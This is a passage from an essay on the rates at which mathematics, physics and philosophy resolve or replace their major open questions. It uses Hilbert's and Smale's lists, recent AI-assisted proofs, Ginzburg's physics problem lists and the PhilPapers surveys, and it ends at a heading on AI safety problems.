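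A harder problem for both studies is that a conjecture settled within a few years may never become famous enough to get a Wikipedia entry. If a subject's conjectures are settled at a true rate of 5% a year, the average wait is 20 years. But if they become famous only after staying open for 20 years, the famous ones will have waited 40 years on average, and a study of them would put the rate at 2.5%. Hisano and Sornette thought their list was probably missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to settle.

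Fame can also make the rate look too high, because, as Bergal notes, people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. Nobody has measured either bias, so it is unclear whether the true rate for all hard questions is above or below 1%. The studies are better evidence about questions that are already famous, and most published lists contain at least some of those.

### Have AI systems changed the rate?

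Smale's list gives a rough test, because he fixed it long before the AI results. At the end of 2025 it had 15 problems without a full solution, and three were solved in 2026. If each had a 1% chance of being solved per year, the chance of three or more in one year would be about 1 in 2,400. Leaving out Navier–Stokes, the least secure of the three solutions, the chance of two or more would be about 1%. Almost any long record contains an unusual year, but this one coincided with a major change in the tools.

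Problems on other fixed lists were also solved quickly. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) records many conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, and in work reported in May 2026, AlphaProof Nexus proved 44 of a set of 492. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that by August the best model had resolved 147 of the same 492, or 30%. Most of these conjectures are obscure. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) covers 49 open research problems that experts had graded for importance in advance. By autumn, AI systems had solved five alone, and people working with AI had solved another five. The ten solved problems included 8 of the 40 in the two lower grades (20%) and 2 of the only 9 in the two higher grades (22%).

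These shares should not be read as annual rates. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least an even chance of resolving. After they removed those already solved or badly stated, the model resolved nine of the remaining 87 in about three weeks. Its own probabilities implied that it would resolve 54. At 1% a year, one would expect fewer than one resolution in a year, but the model had picked these problems for their estimated chance of success. It had also tried and failed on most of the rest, so another three weeks with the same model would probably yield much less.

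The constant-rate model handles such bursts poorly, because one tool can affect many questions at once. Hadamard matrices are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Liu (2026) records in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that in August three people working with Claude announced matrices of all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. A matrix of the previous smallest missing size was found in 2005. If the twelve sizes were treated as independent questions, announcing answers to all of them together would look almost impossible.

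As with the Erdős problems, part of the change is that the problems are getting more attention. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) observes that a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, while the best autonomous AI results have come from working through entire lists. If this extra attention explains much of the rise, the rate should fall again once AI systems have been through the lists, unless stronger models keep coming out.

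Counting successes cannot show how far the rate has risen. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) found 717 mentions of named open problems in mathematics papers whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI. In 510 of these mentions (71%), the papers' authors described the problem as fully resolved. Like the AI companies' announcements, these papers probably leave out most failed attempts.

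### Fields without an agreed standard of proof

Bergal suggests applying the mathematical waiting times to theoretical problems in AI only to the extent that the two kinds of problem are alike. One important difference is how easily their resolutions can be dated, since a hazard rate requires a date for each. An accepted proof usually provides one, but when specialists accept an answer gradually, or some never do, whoever codes the list has to choose the date. Even on Hilbert's list, different codings change the implied rate almost fourfold.

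The formula also assumes that every question will be resolved if people wait long enough. Survival statistics can relax this assumption with a cure fraction, the share of cases in which the event never happens (*Is there a cap on longevity?*, 2021). On an open-problem list, this would include questions that dissolve, such as the continuum hypothesis. Khaitan and colleagues removed five of their 100 conjectures because the statements were unclear or lacked a condition, even though they came from a specialized branch of mathematics. The fraction should be larger in fields with looser questions, where a low resolution rate may reflect the wording of the list more than the difficulty of the work.

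Answers in other fields are also less permanent. Mathematicians rarely have to withdraw an accepted proof, as they did with the 21st problem, but new data can overturn an answer in an empirical field. A practical answer can also stop working. A method for controlling today's AI systems may fail on more capable ones, and anyone who had marked the question as resolved would have to reopen it. The formula cannot account for reopened questions, because its share of resolved questions can only rise.

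## Do the natural sciences answer and replace their main questions?

Physicists have added major questions much faster than they have removed them, if one long-running list is a fair guide. In *What problems of physics and astrophysics are of special importance and interest* (1971), the Soviet physicist Vitaly Ginzburg listed 17 problems, and he kept revising the list for more than thirty years. He presented a version with 30 problems, including 16 of the original 17, in his Nobel lecture on 8 December 2003, summarized in the Nobel Prize's *Vitaly L. Ginzburg*.

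Ginzburg made every version of the list himself, which makes the changes more informative. He wrote that he had never known anyone to read a committee's list with much interest. He made his own for students and stressed that the choice was personal. He counted something as a problem only if the nature of the answer was still unclear. Building a more powerful laser did not qualify, however difficult it might be, because physicists already understood how lasers work.

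### The 1971 problems in the 2003 list

The table matches each problem of 1971 with an entry from 2003.

| Problem in 1971 | Entry in 2003 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled nuclear fusion | 1 | Nothing |
| High-temperature superconductivity | 2 | Room-temperature superconductivity added |
| New substances, such as metallic hydrogen and "anomalous water" | 3 | Anomalous water removed |
| Metallic exciton liquid in semiconductors | None | Removed |
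| Second-order phase transitions (changes of state without latent heat) | 6 | Cooling to very low temperatures added |
| Superheavy elements | 13 | Exotic nuclei added |
| Masses of the elementary particles | 14 | Quarks and gluons added |
| Fundamental length (a smallest possible distance) | 17 | Merged with the next problem |
| Particle collisions at very high energies | 17 | Merged with the previous problem |
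| CP violation (a difference between matter and mirror-image antimatter) | 18 | Nothing |
| Tests of general relativity | 21 | Nothing |
| Gravitational waves | 22 | Detection named explicitly |
| Cosmology | 23 | Inflation and the cosmological constant added |
| Quasars and galactic nuclei | 26 | Formation of galaxies added |
| Neutron stars and pulsars | 24 | Supernovae added |
| Origin of cosmic rays, gamma rays and X-rays | 28 | Narrowed to cosmic rays of the highest energies |
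| Neutrino astronomy | 30 | Neutrino oscillations added |

The 16 surviving problems fill 15 entries, because two of them merged. The other 15 entries are new, so turnover is 15/30, or 50%. Turnover is high because the list grew from 17 entries to 30, not because the field replaced its questions quickly. Only one of the 17 old problems (6%) had gone. If Ginzburg had kept all the survivors and stopped at 17 entries, he would have had room for two new ones, and turnover would have been 12%.

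The problem that left the list was answered. When light frees an electron in a semiconductor, it leaves behind a hole that acts like a positive charge. At low temperatures the electron and hole pair up into an exciton, which resembles a large, weakly bound hydrogen atom. In 1971 physicists were starting to test whether densely packed excitons would condense into drops of liquid metal. Ten years later, Ginzburg (1981) reviewed his list under the same title, *What problems of physics and astrophysics are of special importance and interest*, and called the problem "basically solved" because physicists had produced the liquid and studied it in detail. Research continued, and Tikhodeev (1985), in *The electron-hole liquid in a semiconductor*, reviewed work on how the drops move and how they respond to electric, magnetic and mechanical forces.

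The problem of anomalous water disappeared for a different reason. Several laboratories had reported that pure water in thin quartz tubes could turn into a new form, 40% denser than usual. Others found that the samples were contaminated. When Ginzburg sided with the doubters in 1971, some of the researchers who had reported the new form wrote to the journal advising him not to draw premature negative conclusions. Soon afterwards it became clear that the liquid was ordinary water with impurities. This settled that anomalous water does not exist, which made questions about its structure moot.

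None of the 17 problems was simply dropped, though smaller questions were. Ginzburg and his colleague Aleksandr Sobyanin, partly with G. F. Zharkov, had predicted that a temperature difference would make superfluid helium flow around a ring-shaped vessel with two unequal bottlenecks. Experimenters observed the flow, and Ginzburg saw interesting possibilities for further work. But by 2003 he knew of nobody who had taken an interest in it for 20 years. He and Sobyanin had stopped working on superfluidity during the upheavals in the Soviet Union and Russia that began in the late 1980s.

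### How an answer changes the question

Physicists had answered the original questions under some of the 16 surviving headings. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but in 1971 no known material did so above about 21 kelvin (−252 °C). Ginzburg asked whether a metal could remain superconducting at 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, or even at room temperature. He thought such a metal might be discovered very soon or might prove impossible. Physicists made the first high-temperature superconductors in 1986 and 1987. Ginzburg kept the heading in his 2003 lecture but now asked how these materials work and under what conditions room-temperature superconductors might form.

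The problem of particle masses changed even more. By 1971 physicists had found many supposedly elementary particles and could not explain their masses. One of several proposals was that many of them are made of quarks, and Ginzburg gave it three lines. In 1974 experimenters discovered new particles that a fourth kind of quark could explain, and the quark idea became widely accepted. By 1981 Ginzburg was asking why quarks never appear on their own, how many kinds there are, and whether they are made of something smaller.

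Quarks also made it less clear what the original question meant. A hydrogen atom consists of a proton and an electron because a small amount of energy can separate them. A neutron can decay into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, but it does not consist of them, since a proton in some nuclei can turn into a neutron. Electrons scatter off a proton as if it contained three point-like particles, yet nobody has separated one. Ginzburg compared quarks to the poles of a magnet, which always come in pairs however often the magnet is cut. An answer in physics can therefore show that the question used the wrong concepts, whereas a mathematical conjecture keeps its meaning once proved, even though the proof may change what others ask next.

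Empirical questions are also often answered by degrees. Near a phase transition, a magnet's response to a magnetic field grows roughly as 1/(T − T_c)^γ, where T is the temperature and T_c the transition temperature. Lev Landau's theory gave γ = 1, but by 1971 new scaling laws combined with measurements pointed to about 4/3. In 1981 Ginzburg acknowledged great advances in the theory but still thought it far from complete, partly because it could not describe flow, sound and other processes near the transition. Kenneth Wilson won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of these phenomena in 1982. Ginzburg kept the problem on his list for another two decades, although someone who went by the Nobel committee's decisions would probably have marked it as resolved that year.

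Fusion research has advanced, but it has not met the standard Ginzburg set in 1971, when he wrote that the problem would be solved once fusion could be used to generate power. With the insulation then available, a self-sustaining doughnut-shaped reactor would have needed a tube 14 metres in radius, even with a very strong magnetic field. By 1981 he saw no special reason to doubt that magnetic confinement could work, but testing it required ever larger machines. In December 2022 a laser experiment in California released more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel, though running the lasers took far more electricity than the fusion released.

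Experimental answers can also be wrong. In 1978 a laboratory reported signs of possible superconductivity in copper chloride at 150 to 200 kelvin. Ginzburg thought in 1981 that high-temperature superconductivity might already have been achieved, but he later dated the first high-temperature superconductors to 1986. In 1976 a leading journal published a claim to have discovered elements 116 and 126, which was also mistaken. Checking a proof can take years, but in these cases other laboratories had to repeat the work before anyone could tell whether there was an answer.

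Changes to the list made its entries harder to resolve. By 2003 Ginzburg was using it as a "physical minimum", a set of topics that every physicist should know something about. Entries such as "Surface physics. Clusters." name areas of research rather than questions that researchers could resolve. This change in the list's use probably explains part of its growth from 17 entries to 30.

### Where the new questions came from

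Many of the new entries in 2003 came from discoveries nobody was looking for, whereas Hilbert expected new problems to come from solving old ones. Astronomers first reported gamma-ray bursts in 1973, and chemists discovered fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, in 1985. The behaviour of matter in extremely strong magnetic fields was a fairly abstract topic until 1967 and 1968, when astronomers found pulsars, whose surface fields are millions of times stronger than those in laboratories.

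Other entries followed from better instruments. Ginzburg left surface physics off the 1971 list but added it after experimenters learned to prepare clean surfaces and examine them with electrons, ions and light. Liquid crystals had been known for decades, but physicists treated them as a curiosity until they became useful in technology.

Some new entries were successor questions in the strict sense. Once physicists understood the exciton liquid, they could ask how it behaved in semiconductors that are effectively one- or two-dimensional. Once a theory had unified the electromagnetic and weak nuclear forces, they could ask whether the strong nuclear force could be included too.

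Discoveries can lead a field to replace questions it hasn't answered, so this pattern is not always the warning sign it appeared to be in the earlier table of four cases. Ginzburg thought physicists had done a great deal in 30 or 35 years, but that "not very much essentially new has appeared". His own knowledge also shaped his list. He called his brief treatment of quarks in 1971 a failure of insight, and in 2003 he left out quantum computers because he did not understand them well enough.

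### The list since 2003

Gravitational waves are the clearest case of a question on the list that was answered later. On 14 September 2015, the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded waves from a pair of merging black holes. Researchers have since used such signals to study black holes and neutron stars, which are also on the list.

In 2012 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle predicted by the Standard Model. This settled part of two entries, one on the unified theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces and one on the Standard Model. It did not settle the rest of the Standard Model entry, which includes the unification of all the forces and whether protons decay.

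Both questions about high-temperature superconductivity that mattered to Ginzburg in 2003 remain open. Physicists still disagree about the mechanism in the copper-based materials discovered in the 1980s. Some hydrogen-rich compounds superconduct at around 250 kelvin, but only at pressures of more than a million atmospheres. Researchers have made elements up to number 118, but none of their isotopes of element 114 has the 184 neutrons that theorists in 1971 thought would make it unusually stable.

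A strict reader might therefore count two of the 17 problems of 1971, the exciton liquid and gravitational waves, as resolved by late 2026 (12%). A more generous reader could add phase transitions and also high-temperature superconductivity, since the original question was whether it was possible (24%). Under the constant-rate formula used for the mathematical lists, these figures correspond to about 0.2% and 0.5% a year. The equivalent figures for Hilbert's problems were 0.3% and 1.1%, so physics looks rather slow by this measure, though few people would call it stagnant.

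### Science magazine's 125 questions

In 2005 the magazine *Science* published 125 questions to mark its 125th anniversary. The editors looked for questions that scientists had a good chance of answering within 25 years, or at least learning how to answer. One was why humans have so few genes. This was a successor question, because researchers could ask it only after sequencing the human genome and finding about 25,000 genes, far fewer than many had expected.

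Other questions on the list have no obvious point at which a reviewer could call them resolved. Making an effective HIV vaccine would answer "Is an effective HIV vaccine feasible?" with a yes, but no number of failed trials would prove that the answer is no. "What is the universe made of?" covers both dark matter and dark energy, and physicists could explain one but not the other.

*Science* worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University on another 125 questions in 2021, the year of the university's 125th anniversary. Both lists have 125 questions because each marked a 125th anniversary, and they had different makers. Turnover between them would therefore be weaker evidence about science than turnover between Ginzburg's lists.

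### Thriving with a founding question unanswered

Ginzburg kept three "great problems" separate from his 30: why time has a direction, how to interpret quantum mechanics, and whether physics alone can explain the origin of life and thought. All three are older than his first list.

Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each possible result of a measurement, and its predictions have been extremely accurate. Physicists disagree about what happens when a measurement produces one result and not another. According to the usual form of the Copenhagen interpretation, the theory is about what observers will find, and it makes no sense to ask what a particle was doing beforehand. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of reality. When *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers in 2025, a century after the theory's creation, 36% favoured Copenhagen,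 15% favoured many worlds, and the rest held other views or were undecided.

Physicists could keep working despite this disagreement because the main interpretations predict the same experimental results. An engineer designing a laser does not need to choose between them. Physicists also had plenty of other evidence of progress, including the successful predictions that Lakatos looked for. In 1981 Ginzburg noted that theorists expected a sixth quark, though there was not even indirect evidence for it. Experimenters found it in the 1990s.

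The argument over interpretation also produced results. In 1964 John Bell proved that if measurement results depend only on local properties that particles carry, some correlations between distant particles cannot exceed a certain limit. Quantum mechanics predicts correlations above that limit, and experiments have confirmed them. These correlations are now used in quantum cryptography. Counting answers would miss most of what the question contributed, as it would have for Fermat's Last Theorem before its proof.

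The question of how life began also has little effect on most of the science around it, since biologists can find out how cells work without knowing how the first ones formed. Ginzburg thought the question would be fully settled only when someone created "life in a test-tube". Even that might not settle it, because the experiment would show one way life can begin, and life on Earth could have begun in another.

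An unanswered question does more damage when other work depends on the answer. Ginzburg pointed out in 1981 that theorists could not reliably predict the temperature at which a complicated compound would become superconducting. Experimenters looking for better superconductors therefore had only rough guidance and had to keep making and testing new materials.

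## Why do philosophy's main questions persist?

Philosophers still disagree about almost all of their founding questions, including whether we have free will, how the mind relates to the body and what makes an action right, whereas physicists have answered many of theirs and left a few open. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, David Chalmers (2014) thinks philosophy has obviously made some progress and asks why it has made less than mathematics and the natural sciences.

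### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers claims that philosophers have not converged on the truth about their big questions to a large extent, where "large" means as much as mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. He argues from two premises:

- **Empirical premise:** there has not been large convergence on answers to philosophy's big questions.
- **Bridging premise:** if there has not been large convergence on answers, there has not been large convergence on true answers.

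A big question is one that members of the field would count as big at a given time. Chalmers fixes the list at the start of the period, because disagreement is part of what makes a question big, and today's big questions would therefore show little agreement in any field. Convergence is the increase in agreement, between the start and end of the period, on the answer that is dominant at the end. He leaves the exact measure open but suggests adapting a standard statistic, Krippendorff's alpha:

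Agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose a question has two possible answers. If everyone picked one at random, half of all pairs of people would disagree, and the agreement score uses that rate as its baseline. If philosophers split 50–50, the score is 0. If they later split 90–10, only 18% of pairs disagree, and the score is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

The bridging premise could be false, even though it sounds like a truism. Scientists might have converged on false theories while philosophers converged slightly on true ones. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely, especially if each question has a few broad answers that cover all the possibilities. For example, the broad claim that matter is made of atoms can still be true even if a detailed theory of matter turns out to be wrong.

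### Russell's questions a century later

Chalmers's argument depends mostly on its empirical premise. He compares Hilbert's problems, most of which he counts as at least partly solved, with the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). He finds that none of Russell's questions has led to universal agreement and almost none has come close.

The 2009 PhilPapers Survey, which Chalmers ran with David Bourget, shows roughly where some of Russell's questions stood 97 years later. They sent thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking analytic tradition, and about 47% replied. Respondents could accept or lean towards one of two to four options, or give another answer, such as that the question was unclear. The table matches five of Russell's questions with the closest ones in the survey.

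| Russell's question | His answer in 1912 | Philosophers' answers in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Do physical objects exist independently of our minds? | Yes, though he could not prove it | Yes, and we can know about them 82%; scepticism 5%; idealism 4% |
| Can we know anything independently of experience? | Yes | Yes 71%; no 18% |
| Do universals, such as whiteness, exist? | Yes | Abstract objects exist 39%; they do not 38% |
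| What makes a belief true? | Correspondence with a fact | Correspondence 51%; two rival theories 32% |
| Why expect the future to resemble the past? | A principle that experience cannot prove | Not asked |

The question in the first row is the only one of the survey's thirty on which a single view had more than 80% support. The leading view had between 70% and 80% on three questions, between 60% and 70% on three more, and less than 60% on the other 23.

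Some of these figures overstate the disagreement. On the nature of time, 58% chose neither of the two theories offered, but many of them may not have studied the subject. Disagreement about the external world may be greater than the figures suggest. Chalmers notes that the bigger question is how we know that the world exists, and people who agree that we do know may disagree about how.

The comparison with Hilbert is suggestive, but it rests on one list from each field, and Landau's unsolved problems show how much the choice of list matters. Russell wrote in his preface that he had kept mainly to questions on which he thought he could say something positive and constructive, which suggests that he did not pick hopeless ones. If each of the five questions in the table had had the 1% annual chance of resolution estimated for famous mathematical conjectures, the chance of all five staying open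 from 1912 to 2014 would have been about 0.6%.

### How far did answers move in eleven years?

A single survey can show how much philosophers agree at one time, but not whether they are converging. To measure convergence, Chalmers would want surveys from 1909, 1809 and earlier, with matching ones for mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Each would ask respondents what the big questions were and how they answered those from earlier surveys. Nobody ran such surveys, so his claim about past centuries is partly a prediction of what they would have shown.

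Bourget and Chalmers repeated the PhilPapers Survey in 2020, with 100 questions and a wider population of about 7,700 philosophers, of whom 23% replied.

| Question | Leading answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 82% | 80% |
| God | Atheism | 73% | 67% |
| Free will | Compatible with a world governed by strict laws | 59% | 59% |
| Morality | There are objective moral truths | 56% | 62% |
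| Mind | Physicalism (everything about the mind is physical) | 57% | 52% |

Support for the main alternative to physicalism rose from 27% to 32%. Among those who took a side, the agreement score fell from about 0.13 to 0.06. Differences of a few points may arise because the two surveyed populations differed and the 2020 respondents could endorse more than one option. Still, none of the five answers moved close to consensus, and support fell for both atheism and physicalism, the two answers towards which Chalmers thought philosophers had converged over the past two centuries.

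Eleven years is too short to prove much. Chalmers names eight of the 2009 questions as examples of big questions. Even if each had a 1% chance of being resolved per year, there would be a 41% chance that none would be resolved by 2020. Russell's list is better evidence of persistence because philosophers have had a century to work on it.

### Why arguments do not settle the questions

Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations that almost nobody in the field disputes, and both can reach surprising conclusions from them. Chalmers argues that in philosophy, the case for a strong conclusion nearly always has a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much.

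An argument about zombies illustrates this. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined creature physically identical to a person but with no conscious experience. Critics of physicalism argue that we can conceive of zombies, that zombies are therefore possible, and that if they are possible, the physical facts cannot be all there is to consciousness. In the 2009 survey, 16% of philosophers rejected the first step, saying that zombies are inconceivable, and another 36% rejected the second, saying that zombies are conceivable but not possible. Only 23% accepted that they are possible. A physicalist can avoid the conclusion by rejecting either step.

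Philosophical arguments usually lead to what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". Philosophers learn which further claims their view commits them to, give up its cruder versions and keep the rest. They do agree on many smaller questions, especially when one counterexample can refute a general claim. For example, philosophers once commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. But someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time has a justified true belief that seems to fall short of knowledge. Most philosophers now reject the definition, but they have not agreed on a replacement.

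Philosophers can keep disagreeing by denying each other's premises, but this does not explain why these questions lack premises everyone accepts. Chalmers considers several deeper explanations. Philosophers may be using the same words in different senses, the questions may be too far from any data, or some may have no objective answer. The profession may reward disagreement, or human minds may be badly suited to philosophy. He thinks each explanation may be partly right, but that none yet explains what is distinctive about the questions. Peter van Inwagen and Colin McGinn suspect that humans are not intelligent enough to answer them, and Chalmers sees no strong reason to accept or reject that view.

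### Questions that leave philosophy

Russell offered a different explanation in the last chapter of his 1912 book. Once definite knowledge about a subject becomes possible, he wrote, people stop calling it philosophy and it becomes a separate science, leaving philosophy with the questions that nobody can yet answer. Astronomy was once part of philosophy, Newton called his physics "natural philosophy", and psychology had recently separated too.

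If Russell was right, a count of the questions philosophers now work on will make the field look stuck. Suppose philosophers had twenty big questions in 1800 and researchers have since answered eight, each of which moved to a new science. Someone who looks only at philosophy departments today will find twelve old questions and no answers, even though 40% of the original list has been resolved.

Timothy Williamson (2005) describes why questions might leave philosophy. Philosophers tolerate so much dissent that even after someone solves a problem, an ingenious colleague can challenge an assumption of the solution and still count as doing philosophy. Progress therefore tends to take the form of new disciplines that tolerate less dissent, such as logic and formal semantics (the mathematical study of meaning). On this account, questions leave partly because the people working on them start to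 insist on shared assumptions.

Chalmers accepts that questions leave philosophy in this way, but replies that this explains the lack of convergence in philosophy and does not refute it. Unless chance determined which questions left, they must also have differed in some way from those that stayed, and Russell's account does not identify the difference.

The new sciences have also left many of the old questions unanswered. Psychologists have discovered a great deal about perception and memory without settling how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about what meaning is. Chalmers thinks physicists and logicians have come closer to answering theirs. He still expects the share of philosophy's questions that have been resolved to be far below that of the sciences, even if the count starts in 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated, and includes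 everything later resolved in psychology, logic, linguistics and economics. That seems plausible for Russell's questions, but nobody has done the count for a list from 1809.

### Has the mind–body problem changed?

Daniel Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, disputes the premise that philosophy's main questions persist. He distinguishes topics, such as the relation between mind and body, from problems, which are particular questions about those topics. Topics last for centuries, but he argues that philosophers have solved many of the old problems about them, and that people miss this because the new problems resemble the old ones.

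His main example is the mind–body problem as René Descartes posed it in the seventeenth century. Stoljar presents it as a conflict between three claims:

- Every truth is a truth about extension (the way things take up space) or depends on such truths.
- Truths about thought are not truths about extension and do not depend on them.
- There are truths about thought.

These claims cannot all be true. Descartes gave up the claim that every truth is about extension. Because he believed that matter is extension, he concluded that thought is not material. Later scientists and philosophers also rejected the claim, but because they came to think that matter fills space and is not the same thing as space. Even if thought does not depend on extension, then, it might still depend on matter. Descartes's argument therefore fails, and Stoljar counts his problem as solved.

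Stoljar argues that philosophy can make progress even though philosophers are still arguing about consciousness and matter, because solving a problem in any field usually leads to others. If a historian showed that the First World War caused the Second, people would ask what caused the First, but the historian would still have made progress. Stoljar also answers the complaint that philosophers only ever rule things out. He replies that when three plausible claims conflict, rejecting or changing one of them is the only way to solve the problem.

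We can check whether the problem has really changed by reading the texts. Stoljar has good evidence that Descartes's own argument depended on the discarded view of matter. Descartes claimed to understand both thought and matter clearly enough to see that they are distinct, and this was plausible for matter only because geometry seemed to reveal what extension is.

The evidence from Descartes's critics is less favourable to Stoljar's view. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body. Her question doesn't depend on a particular view of matter, and philosophers still ask it. It has also become harder to answer. Chalmers notes that physics provides evidence that physical events have only physical causes, which puts serious pressure on the view that a non-physical mind affects the body. This is progress on her question, but it doesn't solve it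 in the way Stoljar describes.

Another check is to replace "extension" with "the physical facts, whatever they are." The conflict returns, in a form close to what philosophers debate today. Today's problem also doesn't seem to be a successor question, because Thomas Hobbes and Descartes were already arguing about whether matter can think. It therefore seems better to count Descartes's argument as refuted and the question of whether consciousness is physical as persistent.

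Peter Slezak (2018) takes a similar view in *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, a reply to Stoljar with the same title as Stoljar's chapter. He argues that controversies in the philosophy of mind have stayed essentially the same since the seventeenth century, and that Stoljar overlooked this by avoiding the historical evidence.

Stoljar's other main example, David Hume's problem of induction, corresponds to the question about the future in Russell's book and has a similar weakness. Stoljar argues that Hume assumed a rational inference must guarantee its conclusion, and so thought it irrational to infer from the emeralds we have seen that all emeralds are green. Almost all philosophers now reject that assumption. But rejecting it does not answer Hume's other argument, that defending such inferences by their past success is circular because it assumes that the future will resemble the past.

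### Do philosophers build on each other's answers?

Stoljar's optimism requires philosophers to retain the answers they find. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (London School of Economics, 2026), Lewis Ross, a philosopher at the school, sees an obstacle to this in how philosophers work. They now divide their labour much as scientists do, breaking big questions into smaller ones and publishing thousands of papers on them. But they are notoriously reluctant to rely on each other's published findings, and most papers seem to increase disagreement.

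In a science, dividing a big question into smaller ones works because a chemist can use another laboratory's measurement without repeating it. If every philosopher reopens the smaller questions before using the answers, nobody can combine a hundred of those answers to settle the big question.

Philosophers' reluctance to rely on one another's answers may be a result of their disagreement as well as a cause. Two equally able experts often give opposite answers to a big question, so relying on one of them would be arbitrary. Logicians rely on one another's proofs because they agree on what a proof is. This suggests that telling philosophers to trust each other more would not help much unless they first agreed on how to check an answer.

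Ross is more hopeful than this diagnosis suggests. He proposes looking for progress in small research communities rather than in the whole profession, and suggests that many big questions may in some sense already have been answered. That could be true, but an outsider could not use such answers to mark a question as resolved, because rival communities hold incompatible answers with equal confidence.

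### Is convergence the right measure?

Agreement matters only if it is a sign of truth. Julia Smith (2024) argues in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* that agreement among philosophers often is not. She starts from Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns people voting independently on a question with a right answer. If each is more likely than not to be right, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

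Smith thinks philosophers may be independent enough for the theorem to apply, but sees no good reason to believe they are right more often than not on many of their questions. People tend to judge evidence by whether it supports what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, and each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing. Intelligence does not seem to protect against this bias. Smith argues that researchers in other disciplines are less exposed to its effects.

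The history of the analytic–synthetic distinction gives some reason to share her doubts. The distinction separates sentences that are true because of their meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from those that are true because of how the world is. Willard Van Orman Quine attacked it in 1951, and it was unpopular for decades afterwards. Chalmers attributes this partly to Quine's power in the profession and influence on graduate students. By 2009, 65% of philosophers accepted the distinction. Someone who had marked the question as resolved at the height of Quine's influence would have had to reopen it.

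Smith's argument weakens Chalmers's conclusion less than it seems to, because disagreement limits how many philosophers can be right, even if agreement does not show that they are. In 2009, 57% accepted physicalism and 27% rejected it, so at most 57% had the right answer. A lack of convergence is therefore good evidence that the profession as a whole does not know the answer.

Arnon Keren argues in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy* that philosophers' main goal is to understand philosophical problems, not to know the answers. If so, they can get closer to that goal while still disagreeing. Keren reports that a majority of philosophers in a later survey by Bourget and Chalmers accepted or leaned towards this view of the goal. In the same survey, 46.6% thought philosophy had made a little progress and 41.7% a lot.

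Chalmers agrees that philosophers understand the issues much better than they did, but says they are lowering their sights by settling for understanding instead of answers. The larger problem is that understanding is hard to measure. Philosophers would need a way to tell if theirs had not improved, and a field's members are poorly placed to judge that.

Helen Beebee (2025), in *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, compares philosophy to a machine whose product is easier to observe: a public stock of viable theories, meaning theories that are reasonably complete, plausible and consistent with the evidence. The product does not depend on what philosophers believe. This is a good description of what philosophers publish, and someone could count the theories. But the count can rise even if nobody eliminates a theory, so it would not distinguish a field that is answering its questions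 from one that is only adding options.

Grace Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, argues that agreement among philosophers may be a bad sign. She imagines two large, long-lived communities of philosophers, both full of books, conferences and clever arguments. In one, most people agree on the fundamental questions, while in the other they never agree for long. Many readers will feel that something must be wrong with the community that agrees. Helton concludes that either such agreement is a sign of some defect or our present methods are too primitive to produce philosophical knowledge.

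She recognizes that not everyone shares this reaction, and offers a separate argument based on how hard it is to imagine an ideal community reaching agreement by present methods. People may react this way because they suspect dogma, since she describes what these philosophers believe but not how they came to agree. Nobody thinks mathematicians are dogmatic for accepting a proof they can check, so how people came to agree seems to matter more than how many agree.

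### How to recognize a field that exports its answers

To tell whether a field is stuck or its answered questions have moved to other fields, we have to take an old list of its questions and look for answers in those fields. If philosophy's answered questions have moved, some that were central in 1912 should now have agreed answers in physics, linguistics or psychology textbooks. Those answers must address the questions as originally worded. A linguist who can calculate the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words has answered an important question, but not the question of how words come to mean anything.

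When another field answers a philosophical question, the answer should also change the work of the philosophers who still study it. Relativity, for example, has no single present moment shared by the whole universe. This is a problem for presentism, the view that only the present exists. Some philosophers still defend presentism, but they have to explain how it fits with the physics. If philosophers wrote about time as though relativity did not exist, that would suggest they had lost the question to physics without learning from the answer.

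Repeated surveys could show whether philosophers are making progress on the remaining questions. In a stuck field, support for the main answers would rise and fall for decades, while the answers and the reasons for them stayed much the same. A steady rise in support for one answer would be a better sign, especially if people who had been undecided or had held a different view adopted it after a new argument or discovery. A rise that came only from departments hiring people who already agreed would reflect hiring rather than progress on the question.

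On present evidence, parts of logic and the study of meaning have moved from philosophy into other fields, while most of the questions in Russell's book remain open in philosophy. A survey that followed the same philosophers for thirty years and recorded why they changed their minds would be more informative than another comparison of survey totals.

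## What became of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"?

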